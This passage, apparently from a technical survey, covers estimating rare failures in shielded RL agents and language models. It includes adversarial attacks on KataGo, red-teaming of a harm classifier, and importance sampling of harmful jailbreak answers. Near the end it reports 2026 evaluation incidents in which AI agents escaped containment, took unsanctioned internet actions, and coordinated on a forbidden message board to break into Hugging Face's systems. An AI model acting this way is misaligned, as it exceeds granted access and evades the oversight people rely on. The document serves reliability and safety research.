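| Approach | What has to be true | What then follows |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with hard constraints | Perception and predictions are correct, and a safe path exists | The planned path meets the constraints |
| Shield from an abstraction | The environment does nothing outside the abstraction | p = 0 |
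| Shield from estimated probabilities | The estimated ranges contain the true values | p ≤ θ |
| Vignola and colleagues | The smoothness, error limit and noise are as stated, and the sampled models include a close one | Expected cost ≤ d |
| Certificate | The dynamics and the noise are known | p ≤ ε |

Suppose a shielded car would crash once in a billion trips if its perception were always right, but its perception misses an obstacle once in 100,000 trips. The formula then limits p to 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁹, almost all of which comes from perception. Perfecting the shield would lower the limit by only 0.01%. A planner with hard constraints may likewise steer into an obstacle that perception has missed, because the obstacle isn't in its model.

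Not every missed obstacle causes a crash, so the real failure probability could be much lower than this limit, but the proof does not cover what happens once an assumption has failed. To show that perception misses an obstacle on fewer than one trip in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 trips without a miss, by the rule of three. They still need many trips, but only to test perception instead of the whole car. That can be much less work, because they can test perception on recorded drives without waiting for crashes.

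Experiments with shields often avoid this difficulty. In Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the agent only the screen images but read the shield's inputs directly from the game's internal state. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on the depth gauge and oxygen sensor.

Errors in the noise model can matter just as much. A certificate might be based on a model in which gusts never exceed a certain strength, when in fact a stronger one occurs once in 100,000 steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, about one episode in 100 contains a gust that the certificate doesn't cover.

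### Independent back-ups

A common answer is to add a second safety system. Suppose an aircraft has two channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 flights, and it crashes only if both fail. If the failures are independent, it crashes once in a million flights. Engineers could support that figure with about 3,000 tests of each channel without a failure, instead of 3 million tests of the pair.

Real channels often share a power supply, a sensor or a mistake in the specification. For the following table, we assume that some fraction of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables both channels.

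| Failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |

When 10% of failures are shared, the second channel makes the system only about ten times safer, instead of a thousand times. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too. Engineers cannot learn how many failures are shared by testing each channel separately. They would need about 3 million flights without a shared failure to show by testing alone that common causes disable both channels less than once in a million flights.

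A learned policy and its shield are especially likely to fail together if they use the same camera. Fog could lead the policy to choose a dangerous action and also hide the danger from the shield. They might fail together even with separate sensors, because an agent tends to make mistakes in unusual situations, which are also the ones the shield's designers are most likely to have overlooked.

### Whether open environments can be modelled

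Critics of these methods argue that nobody can model a busy street well enough for a proof about it to mean much. Some researchers who use models partly share this worry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered other road users too unpredictable for the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, although their planner still has to predict where those road users will go. Steier advises practitioners to verify a guarantee's assumptions before relying on it, and notes that a condition behind many theoretical results can rarely be checked in practice.

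Defenders reply that some kind of model is unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for one the main drawback of shielding, but say that without it there is no way to tell which actions are unsafe. Vignola and colleagues likewise hold that without prior knowledge, no policy can be considered safe before the robot has tried it. Alshiekh and colleagues agree that a faithful model of the world is hard to obtain, but add that a shield needs only a rough description of whatever affects the safety rules.

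This reply is convincing for a water tank or a car's stopping distance, because a few well-understood quantities determine whether the system is safe. It is much weaker for recognising a pedestrian or predicting what a cyclist will do. A cautious abstraction of a street would have to allow for so many possible events that the car could hardly move, and a less cautious one would leave out things that sometimes happen. The published tests do not settle whether the reply holds in such cases, since most of them involve pendulums, grids and simple games.

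Sampling also assumes, without testing it, that the test episodes resemble those the agent will meet in use. A model's assumptions are at least explicit, and a monitor can check some of them while the agent runs. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the combined machine moves to a special state as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out. The shield's guarantee ends at that point, but the event need not be a crash. Engineers can record it and correct the model, possibly long before the same modelling error causes an accident.

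## When conditions change or an adversary chooses them

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers took its starting poses from 100,000 runs of another trained agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall. The failure rate therefore applies to poses that a competent agent had reached without falling. A developer could not use it to predict how often the humanoid would fall on a slope or after a shove. The adversary had the same limit, because it could choose only among starts that the environment would also produce without it.

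### How far a failure rate can rise

Suppose that start x has probability P(x) in the test and P′(x) in use, and that the agent fails from it with probability f(x) in both. The failure probability in use is then

p′ = Σₓ P′(x) f(x)

If no start is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, each term grows at most W-fold, so

p′ ≤ Wp

If W is 20, a failure rate of one in a million in testing could rise to at most one in 50,000 in use. To be sure of one in a million in use, the tester would have to show a rate of one in 20 million in testing. By the rule of three, that takes 60 million episodes without a failure.

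This bound assumes that only the starts change. If gusts or other drivers also behave differently during the episode, W has to cover the whole sequence of events. If each of 1,000 steps becomes 1% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 21,000 times as likely. The bound also gives no protection against situations that never arose in the test, because W is then infinite.

Another bound covers new situations. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If that distance is D, then

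p′ ≤ p + D

With D at 0.001, an agent that failed once in a million test episodes could fail slightly more than once in 1,000 episodes in use. This would happen if one episode in 1,000 began in a situation that the test never included and the agent could not handle, even if the other 999 were exactly like those in the test.

The two bounds also work together. If all but a fraction η of the situations in use are at most W times as likely as in the test, then

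p′ ≤ Wp + η

For p at one in a million, W at 20 and η at one in 100,000, this gives three in 100,000. More test episodes can reduce only the first term. Evidence about η has to come from the place where the agent will work. Developers can sometimes collect it without running the agent, by recording roads and weather. But showing that η is below one in a million would take about 3 million recorded situations with nothing unfamiliar among them, and someone would have to be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation in the recordings.

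An adversary is an extreme case of changed conditions. If it can choose the start, it will choose the one with the highest f(x), so the average over all starts no longer matters. The search described earlier made the humanoid fail about once in 33 episodes, although every pose came from the tested distribution.

### Attacks on Go programs

Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, learned the game mainly by playing against itself. After its release in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a playing partner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before.

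The researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, to play only against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, because an adversary that lost every game would have had little to learn from.

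The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

When they repeated the attack on the patched program, the new adversary found a weakness that was harder to fix. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo's network wrongly rated as safe, and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions, which took more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically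 estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and won more than 90% of games without computer help against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

### Retraining the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring-attack positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring but in a slightly different way.

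In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two defences of their own. Each program in the table faces an adversary trained to beat it. The last column compares the computing power used for the adversary with that used for the program.

| Program | Training against the attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Adversary's wins with more search | Attack compute |
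|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the first attack's share at 14%.) The rise from 47% to 75% shows that well over a year of extra training had not removed the weakness. It does not prove that KataGo became easier to beat, because the adversaries differed in how they trained and for how long.

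For the version in the last row, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained separately with 5% as much computing power, then won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so the training had made some attacks harder.

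The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images. An adversary beat the new program in 78% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. The original type of network is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspected training by self-play instead.

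Retraining therefore worked well against any one fixed attack, but the protection did not extend far beyond the training examples. The adversaries' rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human, who can save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it. The researchers thought that training on a much larger collection of attacks might succeed, but over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training.

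Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that did not involve rings. They trained an adversary from an early checkpoint, before the ring attack had emerged, and it learned to make the December 2023 version give away two stones for no benefit and then lose a large group. The adversary won 91% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, which is still enough for superhuman play.

### Searching for failures in a text filter

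Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a language task, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). One model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed when it accepted such a continuation. Although it was not a reinforcement learning agent, its failures were also hard to remove because they were too rare to appear often in ordinary data.

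The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote injurious examples that it wrongly accepted, and a language model paraphrased them to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, keeping the total number of training examples the same.

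They also set a strict threshold, accepting a continuation only if the classifier's estimated chance of injury was below about 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but human judges rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones because the story model could generate another continuation after a rejection.

In an ordinary test of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier and the final one each missed two of these. With two misses in a test this size, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 16,000 excerpts. The test was too small to show whether adversarial training had halved the rate or left it unchanged.

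The attacks did reveal a difference. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. The gain is easiest to trust for attacks like those in training, because contractors used the same tool in training and testing. Their later examples tended to describe milder or more ambiguous injuries, although the researchers could still construct more blatant ones.

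The ordinary test also illustrates the bound p′ ≤ Wp. About 2.4% of its excerpts contained an injury. If every excerpt contained one, and the mix of injuries stayed the same, each excerpt with an injury would be about 41 times as likely as before. The failure rate would rise from about one in 50,000 to one in 1,200. People looking for failures found them at a far higher rate than that, because they also chose the injuries and how to describe them.

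### Caution in unfamiliar situations

Testing and retraining cannot cover every situation, so some researchers try to make agents act cautiously when they meet something new. A commenter on alyssavance's post argued that people avoid many accidents this way, for example by slowing down when they see something on the road they don't understand.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, studied whether an agent could learn cautious behaviour without being told what was safe. The agent saw a handwritten digit and chose one of 11 actions. Ten actions each named a digit, earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which represented asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing. An ordinary learner asked for help on fewer than 2% of them, because it usually estimated that at least one of the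 ten digits would earn more.

Their method trained many neural networks to predict rewards, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The networks' predictions were similar for familiar digits but often differed for clothing. All the networks always predicted a reward of 0.25 for the eleventh action. The most cautious version of the method repeatedly drew 20 of these networks and improved the policy using whichever one predicted the lowest reward for that policy. This is close to maximising CVaR at α = 0.05, except that it protects against uncertainty about the rewards instead of bad luck during an episode.

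When the agent planned for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. Many of the letters it treated as digits, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits. It still classified at least 96% of real digits correctly. When it planned for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on only 29%, because the method then chose the networks that were most pessimistic on average rather than for each picture.

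Mohammedalamen and colleagues also reported cautious behaviour in harder tasks, including driving on a grid, where the safe action depended on the situation. They considered only uncertainty about rewards, but an agent also needs to be uncertain about the effects of its actions, such as what its brakes will do on an icy road.

Caution could reduce the η in the combined bound. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is new and the agent would fail in all of them without help. If it asks for help in 89% of these, and help always prevents the failure, new situations cause about one failure in 9,000 episodes instead of one in 1,000. This is a useful improvement but still far from one in a million. The assumption that help always works is optimistic, since a car on a motorway cannot always slow down or wait for instructions safely.

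In the Go attacks, KataGo was highly confident in positions where it was about to lose, so a rule for requesting help when its confidence dropped would often have triggered too late. Disagreement among several networks might have given an earlier warning, although separate networks can share a weakness. People also used the ring attack to beat other strong Go programs trained by different teams.

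### When to use the worst case

Some researchers think that an agent whose mistakes could be catastrophic should meet a worst-case standard. Ziegler and colleagues aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use, including failures caused by changed conditions or an adversary. A good mathematical argument supports this standard. If f(x) is at most ε for every possible start x, the failure probability is at most ε however often each start occurs, and the developer doesn't need to know W or η.

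Tseng and colleagues proposed the standard that a system should never reach a point where a person with ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur can easily defend against the attacks. They noted that no system could meet it in every imaginable environment, since an opponent might deliberately lose whenever it detected a human. The standard therefore has to specify which environments count.

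Others object that worst-case standards require protection against events that would hardly ever happen naturally. Uesato and colleagues noted that research on protecting image classifiers usually aimed to defend against every tiny change to a picture, and that many papers had questioned the practical value of this. The ring attack may never matter to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games. Making a system more robust can also make it worse at its normal job. The version of KataGo hardened over nine rounds lost 66% of its games against the 2022 version it was based on.

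A worst-case standard may also be unattainable. Wang and colleagues pointed out that any Go program must have weaknesses, because perfect play would take far too much computation. In practice, then, it matters how hard those weaknesses are to find, so researchers report how much computation an attack used along with its win rate.

The right reliability standard depends on how conditions arise. If nobody chooses them, as with gusts of wind hitting an aircraft, and developers can sample them or limit how far they will change, the right measure is the probability of failure when situations occur at their natural frequency. Unlike a worst-case standard, this measure accounts for how rarely dangerous situations arise. A worst-case standard fits when someone can choose the situation, try repeatedly and gain from a failure. A more severe failure calls for a lower target ε, but severity alone doesn't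 determine which standard to use.

Many systems face a mixture of the two. If a fraction h of episodes involve an attacker who succeeds with probability q, the overall failure probability is

(1 − h)p + hq

If an agent fails once in a million ordinary episodes and an attacker succeeds half the time, one attack in every 500,000 episodes is enough to double the failure rate. Attacks on a robot in a locked warehouse might well be rarer than that, but this is much harder to assume for a program that anyone can use online, especially once an attack is public. After the ring attack became known, Go players found new variations of it and used them against several other programs.

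## Rare failures in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token partly by chance. Developers turn the model into an agent by letting it use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model is the policy, the prompt is the initial condition, and an episode is everything the agent does until it finishes. Episodes are inexpensive and extremely numerous. A service that handled a billion requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, would fail about 1,000 times a day.

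### Training on groups of answers

Many developers now train language models with a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of answers, perhaps 16, and a program or another model scores them. It then calculates an advantage for each answer:

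A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The policy-gradient update described earlier uses A in place of the return. The group mean serves as the baseline, so the developer does not have to train a second network to predict scores.

If the agent fails once in 10,000 answers, the chance that a group of 16 contains a failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%, which is one group in 625. The other 624 give the algorithm no evidence about the failure. If all the answers in a group have the same score, the group has no effect on training.

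Now suppose that 15 answers score the same and the sixteenth fails, scoring lower by an amount d. The failed answer is 15d/16 below the group mean, and the standard deviation is √15 × d/16. Its advantage is therefore −√15, or −3.87, and each of the others gets +0.26. The penalty d cancels out, so raising it from ten to a million changes nothing. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives −3.75.)

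Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. In the earlier invented example, a risky action returned 1.01 instead of 1, but once in 100,000 episodes it led to a crash with a penalty of 10,000. Suppose a group contains eight risky and eight safe answers and no crash. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the risky answers get an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1. With the same single-parameter policy as before, the group's average push towards the risky answers is 0.5, compared with 0.0025 without normalisation.

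About one such group in 12,500 contains a crash, and the average push from those groups is −0.13. Unlike ordinary policy gradients, which are noisy but correct on average, the average over all groups here favours the risky action, so more training would not correct the mistake.

The effect is less harmful when a failure brings no compensating reward, because updates from the few groups that contain the failure then discourage it, and updates from the other groups do not encourage it. But a huge penalty can hide other differences within a group. If some of the remaining answers are correct and others are merely wrong, they all get an advantage close to +0.26, so the algorithm reinforces the wrong answers almost as strongly as the correct ones.

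Some methods do not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, only subtracts the mean, and the older leave-one-out method compares each answer with the average of the others. Both preserve the size of a penalty, but also the high variance that large, rare penalties cause. DAPO, another 2025 variant, keeps the division and discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. The companies behind the leading commercial models rarely publish enough detail to show which approach they use.

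### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A language model's failure probability depends on which prompts it receives and on randomness in its answers. Most research on estimating rare failures has varied one and held the other fixed.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random prompt would make a model produce a particular token. They always took the model's most likely next token, so each prompt had only one possible result. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model, but they limited each estimation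 method to 65,536 runs.

Two of their four methods used importance sampling, with a proposal distribution that favoured prompts likely to produce the target token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary prompts. In the more successful of these, the researchers split the values recorded for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This gave n² artificial combinations from n prompts, which for 65,536 prompts is again about 4.3 billion. The method can give an estimate above zero for a token that never appeared in the sample, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

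Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The simpler extrapolation method, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation because it does not require finding a failure. Their example was a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes are spread almost evenly.

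They also suggested training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, as in the adversarial training described earlier. With extrapolation, a developer might reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has found. That would avoid one of the main obstacles to training highly reliable agents, but they did not test it.

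Importance sampling sometimes found no prompts that produced the target token, so it estimated a probability of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) pointed out that the scoring rule in the 2024 experiments was undefined for such estimates. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but a tester would not normally know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that remains finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

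Which method did better depended on that choice. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting, the staged method described earlier, to the model's internal values. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their method beat the 2024 extrapolation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A tester looking for reassurance may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds.

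### Rare answers to a single question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how a model's answers to the same prompt vary by chance. They put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model by this measure, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

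Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities using importance sampling, altering the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester could not use it on most commercial models.

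Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. When a request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. Another model then wrote 25 versions of the request with much the same meaning, and for one of them the estimate was 19%. If users were equally likely to send each version, that one alone would bring the overall probability to at least 0.76%. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that similar requests are safe.

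These estimates also depend on a second language model that judges which answers are harmful. If this judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure probability is one in a million, about 99% of flagged answers will be false alarms, and the estimate will be about 100 times too high. More samples do not correct this error, so someone has to check the flagged answers or use a judge that raises fewer false alarms. A judge that misses some harmful answers makes the estimate too low, which is harder to notice because nobody checks the answers it passes.

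Yang and colleagues' method uses an altered copy of the model. In most of their tests, they didn't need a judge because they chose events that a program could check, such as whether a particular token appeared. For 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Preparing each altered copy took another 38,400 samples.

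Yang and colleagues' method does not need an example of the failure, but it needs a smooth score that leads towards one. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, they suggested scoring how likely it is to issue the delete command. Many high-scoring episodes would be harmless because the agent would lack the permissions. Such a score requires more samples, but it is less dangerous than one that misses some ways to fail. They tested the method only on small models and short texts. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one episode, which could make the importance weights much less stable.

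A tester without access to a model's internal values can search through prompts instead. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used the vocabulary of a separate model to turn lists of random numbers into prompts. They applied subset simulation, moving in stages towards prompts that produced longer or more repetitive answers. They tested ten open-weight models for excessive length and repetition, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length only. The method needed as few as 200 prompts to estimate a failure probability.

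The result is the probability of an overlong answer to an artificial kind of prompt, and it changes if the tester uses a different vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warned against treating it as the rate of overlong answers in ordinary use. It is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts. They also noted that OpenAI's method, which estimates failure rates from conversations resembling real use, becomes too imprecise when failures are rare enough.

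### Forecasting failures in a larger deployment

A developer who has tested a model on 1,000 prompts may want to know how it will behave on 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly from Anthropic, proposes a way to predict this. The method first estimates, for each tested prompt, the probability that the model will respond with an unwanted behaviour. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

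Their forecast assumes that whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast failure probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore about 1.7%, although no tested prompt was above 0.01%. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes, gives some reason to expect such a trend but does not guarantee it.

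Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, that share fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

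Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

If a prompt causes a failure once in 1,000 tries, the method treats this as a warning that a similar prompt might cause one half the time. Some failures may give no such warning, for example if the model behaves badly only when it sees a particular phrase and no tested prompt contains anything similar. The forecasts also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, so they do not cover attackers who adapt to the model. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times the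 size of the test, and Jones and colleagues did not check the trend for billions of prompts.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most published tests of agents measure how often the agent completes its task, which is a much more common event than these rare outputs. Developers often report the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, that chance is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, and the chance that all k attempts succeed is sᵏ.

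Agents can rank in opposite orders depending on whether a task counts as solved when at least one of several attempts succeeds or only when all of them do. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance on every task. Both have an average success rate of 80%. In five attempts per task, the second agent solves 99.97% of tasks at least once but only 33% every time. The first scores 80% on both measures. A programmer who can check each attempt and keep the best would prefer the second agent. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision would probably prefer the first, because staff could learn which tasks to keep away from it.

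In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, and ran each task five times. They used GAIA's 165 research and file-handling tasks and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks that had no known errors.

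They used twelve metrics, grouped under four headings.

| Heading | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

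If an agent completes a task in a fraction s of its runs, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is (2s − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric is designed to measure reliability separately from ability.

Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second attempt at tasks they had already solved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with simulated tool faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their average success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of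 their attempts had failed.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. But five runs of each of 26 tasks give only 130 episodes. Even if no episode contained a serious violation, the rule of three would only put the rate of such violations below about 2.3%, and repeated runs of one task are not fully independent. The study provides good evidence about everyday unreliability, which five runs can reveal, but little about failures as rare as one in 10,000.

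METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, publishes two figures that show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% time horizon is the length that it completes in 80% of attempts. METR calculates both from a curve that relates the odds of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

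Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Cutting a task to one-fifth of its length then multiplies the agent's odds of success by four. The table extends the same curve to higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 87 seconds |
| 99.9% | 6 seconds |
| 99.99% | 0.4 seconds |

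The lower rows are far outside the range where the curve can be trusted. They show how little a long 50% horizon implies about high reliability. They also count every uncompleted task as a failure, although most of these failures do no harm, and they leave out cases where an agent completes a task but does serious damage along the way.

### Incidents during tests in 2026

Several serious incidents in 2026 happened during cyber evaluations, which test how well agents can attack computer systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute of agents that escaped containment or used an available connection to affect real systems. Developers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards for these tests.

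Pan and colleagues argue that incident reports help engineers understand causes but do not give failure rates, because they seldom state how many runs had no incident. A figure from the AI Security Institute does include the total number of runs. The institute found 19 unsanctioned internet actions, spread over 10 of 122 runs, according to an August 2026 report in Business Standard.

Agents took an unsanctioned action in 8.2% of runs, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. At that rate, 36 runs of the same evaluation would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one such action. Ordinary sampling is therefore enough to reveal this behaviour, provided that someone runs the evaluation and checks what the agents did. The rate does not carry over to normal use, where the tasks and safeguards differ, and an unsanctioned action is not necessarily a catastrophe.

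The 19 actions were also not independent, since they came from only ten runs. Dependence can be much stronger when agents work together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, after exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have. Because the agents influenced one another, these were not 700 failures in 1,200 independent trials. For the same reason, a test in which all 1,200 behaved well would be much weaker evidence than 1,200 separate runs without a failure.

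### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems in use. Their version states what counts as a failure, the conditions it covers, the test results, and the changes that would require new tests. Evidence expires when the model, its tools or the data it consults change. They would also treat each lasting change an agent makes to itself as a new version that needs testing.

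Such a case is hard to make for a model in training because the model changes with every update. If each episode lasts an hour, 10,000 copies running at once would take 12.5 days to complete the 3 million failure-free episodes required for a target failure rate of one in a million. If training continued during the test, the result would describe a version nearly two weeks old.

A developer could pause training for each test, or rely on tests of the containment system. Containment changes much less often than the model, and engineers can examine its code and network connections directly. But the developer would then have to assume that a later, more capable version of the model cannot find a way out that earlier versions missed.
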